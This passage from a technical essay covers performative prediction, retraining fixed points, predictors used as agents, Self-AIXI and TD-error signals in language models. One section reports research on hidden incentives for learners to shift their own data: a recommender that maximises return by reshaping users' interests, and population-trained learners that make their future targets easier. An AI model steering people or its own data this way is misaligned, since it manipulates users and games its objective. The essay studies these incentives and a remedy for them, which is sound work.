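The best predictor overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points, but it still has the lowest error because its forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering the loss steering, and distinguish it from learning. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data there never provide evidence against the predictor, even if another predictor would do better.

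### When retraining settles down

Organisations usually respond to changing data by retraining. For the coin, each round of retraining replaces $\theta$ with $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.25 rather than the best value of 0.333.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data react weakly enough. Suppose a change of one unit in the parameters shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$, a shift of one unit in the data changes the gradient of the loss by at most $b$, and the loss curves upwards everywhere with strength at least $c$. Retraining then converges if

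$$\frac{\varepsilon b}{c} < 1$$

and each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most this ratio. The proof shows that retraining is a contraction, the property that also gives TD(0) a single fixed point. In a simulation based on real credit data, in which applicants adjusted their features to look creditworthy, retraining converged within a few rounds when they reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly.

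Sometimes no stable point exists. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 and never settles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps in the outcome are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. One remedy is to choose between several predictors at random. If the forecaster chooses with equal probability between a forecast just above 1/2 and one just below it, zeros and ones occur equally often, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on those data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves directly that stable mixtures of predictors exist. It also cites a recent proof that, when the influence is continuous but strong, a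 single stable predictor exists but is hard to find, at least as hard as a Nash equilibrium of a game.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how a penalty on large predictions can stop them from growing without limit when they strongly influence the outcome. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and features those with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it one minute of viewing, and every predicted minute adds two more. Starting from 0, retraining predicts 1 minute, then 3, then 7, and so on without limit. The penalty divides each new prediction by a constant. If the constant is 3, the predictions settle at 1 minute.

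People then watch the video for 3 minutes, so the stable prediction is a third of the true figure. Such predictions still rank videos correctly by quality if the platform's influence is equally strong for all of them. If the influence varies, a mediocre video can rank above a better one.

### Does training reward the predictor for its influence?

A predictor can influence the world without its training favouring that influence. For the coin, we can split the effect of a small change in $\theta$ on the loss into two parts:

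$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta, D(\theta)) = \left.\frac{\partial L(\theta, D(\phi))}{\partial \theta}\right|_{\phi=\theta} + \left.\frac{\partial L(\theta, D(\phi))}{\partial \phi}\right|_{\phi=\theta}$$

The first part is the effect of fitting the current data better, and the second is the effect of changing the data. Supervised training uses only the first, because it treats its examples as fixed. At the coin's stable point, the first part is 0 and the second is −0.1. A larger $\theta$ would therefore reduce the error, but retraining leaves $\theta$ unchanged because the first part is 0. TD(0) leaves out a similar term, the effect of the parameters on its own target.

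The same reasoning applies to a sequence of examples. If today's prediction affects tomorrow's label, the loss on today's example doesn't include that effect. Training then adjusts tomorrow's prediction to fit tomorrow's label, whatever caused it.

A learner of long-term reward does get credit for such effects. Suppose a news recommender earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts a user's click. With one kind of article, it is right 60% of the time. With another, it is right only 50% of the time today, but the article changes the user's interests so that the recommender will be right 90% of the time from tomorrow. The first kind earns more reward today, but with $\gamma$ at 0.9 its return is 6, while the second kind's is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.6$. An agent that maximises return will therefore choose the articles that change the user's interests.

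This credit doesn't depend on bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo agent would also learn to choose the second kind of article, because its observed returns include the later rewards. But a TD learner that only predicts the return of a fixed policy gets no credit for its influence. It moves each prediction towards its target, even if a different prediction would have led people to act in ways that brought more reward.

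A designer can also deliberately choose a loss that rewards a predictor for its effect on outcomes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that, when predictions shape outcomes, the choice of loss can encourage favourable outcomes as well as accuracy.

### Hidden incentives to shift the data

Training can also give this credit by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their future performance by changing their own data. They call the incentive to do this revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and experience would tend to learn the behaviour, and hidden if it wouldn't.

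Their supervised test has two targets, both random numbers that average 0, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both targets normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from it at the next step.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often predicted more than 0.5. The loss for each example was the same as before, but selection favours learners that perform well, and a learner that has made its own data easier performs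 better.

A second test used reinforcement learning with $\gamma$ at 0, so the agent was supposed to care only about the immediate reward. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but reduces the next step's reward by 1. Without population-based training, a policy-gradient agent learned to defect, as intended. With it, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections. This happened even when selection took place after every step. An agent that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating one step ago, so it tends to score higher than an agent that keeps defecting.

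Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any selection. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but Krueger and colleagues had chosen the starting conditions to make this possible. The agent couldn't see its previous move but usually repeated it, so its estimate for each move came mostly from steps that followed the same move. Since $\gamma$ was 0, bootstrapping wasn't the cause.

To reduce the unwanted behaviour, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each change a learner made benefited a different learner. This brought the behaviour down to near its usual level in both tests, with some exceptions in small populations.

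They also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A network learned to predict which article each user would click, and showing an article increased the user's interest in that type. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. But among learners with less than 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Moving learners between copies didn't help here.

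The simulation was built so that recommendations would always change the users, so it isn't evidence of how much real recommenders change theirs. But it shows that the training procedure affects how much the users change, even when the loss stays the same. A company that tests several recommenders on real users and keeps the one with the best results selects in a similar way.

### Predictors used as agents

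A predictor influences what it predicts most directly when its predictions are used as actions. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess by making the moves it predicts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, examine two reasons why such an agent can play badly even if the model predicts its training data perfectly.

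Pedro Ortega and colleagues had described the first, auto-suggestive delusion, in 2021. Suppose an expert trader knows whether a stock will rise or fall, and always buys or sells correctly. A model is trained on the trades and the profits but not the expert's information. It learns that both buying and selling lead to profit, which is true for the expert. When the model itself trades, it has to pick at random, so it loses half the time, but it still predicts a profit. It treats its own choice as evidence that whoever chose the trade knew what the stock would do, when nobody did. Similarly, a language model that guesses who wrote a paper may treat the name it has just written as evidence that the guess was right.

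The second problem, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, concerns the agent's own later choices. In their example, a player chooses between a diamond and a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. The best first choice is therefore a diamond.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. They win 1/4 of the games that start with a diamond and 1/2 of those that start with a heart, so only 1/3 of the winning games start with a diamond. If we ask the model to play as winners do, it starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time, even though it would always pick the other two correctly after a diamond. It makes the same mistake as the lever-room agent, which valued the room at 6 because it expected to pull a lever at random.

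Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is the old one multiplied by the chance of winning after it, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{win} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{win} \mid s)}$$

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
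| Model trained on them and asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in tasks of fixed length with finitely many states and actions, where the only reward is for winning at the end. Every action must start with a probability above 0, since multiplication can't increase a probability of 0. The model also needs the information about who won. If it retrained on all its games without that information, it would learn to copy its current choices, as Byrnes's predictor does while the switch defers to it.

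The researchers tested delusion on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, but the other five varied, and only the experts in the training data knew their settings. They then retrained the model on its own attempts, with failures labelled. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of success with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no information about the five varying settings. Retraining mainly made it predict that its guesses would often fail. A model without expert examples succeeded 0.05% of the time.

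The second experiment used noughts and crosses against a random opponent. After two rounds of retraining, the model's average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which only concerns the limit, where incoherence vanishes, but the better play isn't evidence that incoherence fell steadily.

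### Self-AIXI

An agent can also predict its own future choices and use the prediction to improve on them. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a theoretical agent that does this, called Self-AIXI. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and searches all possible plans. No computer could run AIXI exactly.

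Self-AIXI replaces the search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It keeps a weighted mixture $\xi$ of possible environments and another mixture $\zeta$ of policies it might be following. After the history $h_t$ of everything that has happened so far, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_t, a)$$

This is the action with the highest expected return if the agent afterwards behaves as it predicts. The highest value can't be below the average, so the choice is at least as good as the predicted behaviour. The agent then updates $\zeta$ on the action it took, so its next prediction includes the improvement. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this gradual refinement of action values to TD learning.

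Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, on average over the histories it produces. They assume that the policy mixture includes Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the predicted policy's shortfall from the best return isn't much larger after actions the agent rejects than after those it takes. They expect the second assumption to hold except in unusual cases, but haven't proved it.

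The diamond game shows why the assumption matters. If Self-AIXI expected to choose at random after a diamond, it would value a diamond at 1/4 and start with a heart. Its mistaken prediction about itself could then confirm itself and persist. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI outperformed AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

### TD errors inside language models

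A network trained by supervised learning may carry out something like TD learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Llama 3 70B, which was trained to predict the next token in text. They gave the model simple decision tasks as text and kept its parameters fixed, so it had to learn from the rewards in its prompt.

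In the first task, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward. It often found the best choices over 30 rounds, but a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. A Q-learning model described the model's choices better than a version of Q-learning that considered only immediate rewards.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the TD error of the Q-learning model. When they switched this feature off, the language model did worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. In a second task, predicting the moves of a Q-learning agent on a grid, they found features with correlations of at least 0.75.

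The third task had no rewards. The model saw a random walk through a network of 15 connected points and had to predict the next point. TD learning can also predict which states an agent will visit later, and one feature correlated at 0.60 with the errors in such predictions. The best correlation with ordinary surprise at the next point was only 0.18. Switching off the TD feature reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

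Demircan and colleagues searched many features for the best match, so the correlations alone are weak evidence. Switching features off provides stronger evidence, but it shows only that these features matter for the tasks, and the effects could partly reflect other information the features carry. The study also covers only one model family, and its autoencoders were specific to each task.

A mathematical result shows that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can do the calculation exactly. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Jiuqi Wang and colleagues found parameters with which each layer of a simplified transformer performs one round of batch TD learning on the examples in its input. A 20-layer network would perform 20 rounds before answering. The result doesn't show that Llama does the calculation this way.

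In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for similar signals in models as they solved maths problems. They found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether an answer would be correct. Other small groups of units predicted the TD error after each paragraph of reasoning. Switching off the top 1% of value-predicting units in one of four early layers reduced accuracy on a maths test from 75.2% to 20.3% on average. Switching off random units had almost no effect.

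The study is weaker evidence that the models perform TD learning. Xu and colleagues trained their detectors to predict values and TD errors, so the detectors' success shows that the models contain this information but doesn't show that they use it to update their predictions. The main tests used models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues call the evidence from switching units off preliminary, partly because some of those units may matter only because of their large activations.

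### What changes if the forecast stays private

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which people can react to, from private ones. The distinction shows where supervised and TD learning still differ. Retraining on the coin replaces $\theta$ with $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$. A learner that repeatedly fits its estimate to the one-step TD target makes the same update in a state that always leads back to itself, with reward $\mu$ and discount factor $\varepsilon$. Both estimates converge to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$.

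If the forecaster keeps the coin forecasts private, the coin no longer depends on them, and retraining gives $\theta = \mu$. This removes the feedback because a supervised learner's predictions can affect its targets only by influencing the world. A TD learner's target still contains its own prediction, even if nobody sees or uses it.

That protection disappears if the learner's outputs become its labels, as when developers train a language model on text that earlier models wrote. Hardt shows that a steady supply of real data in such a loop can make the starting model's effect fade over repeated training. Overrides in Byrnes's circuit and rewards in ordinary TD learning play the same role as real data here.
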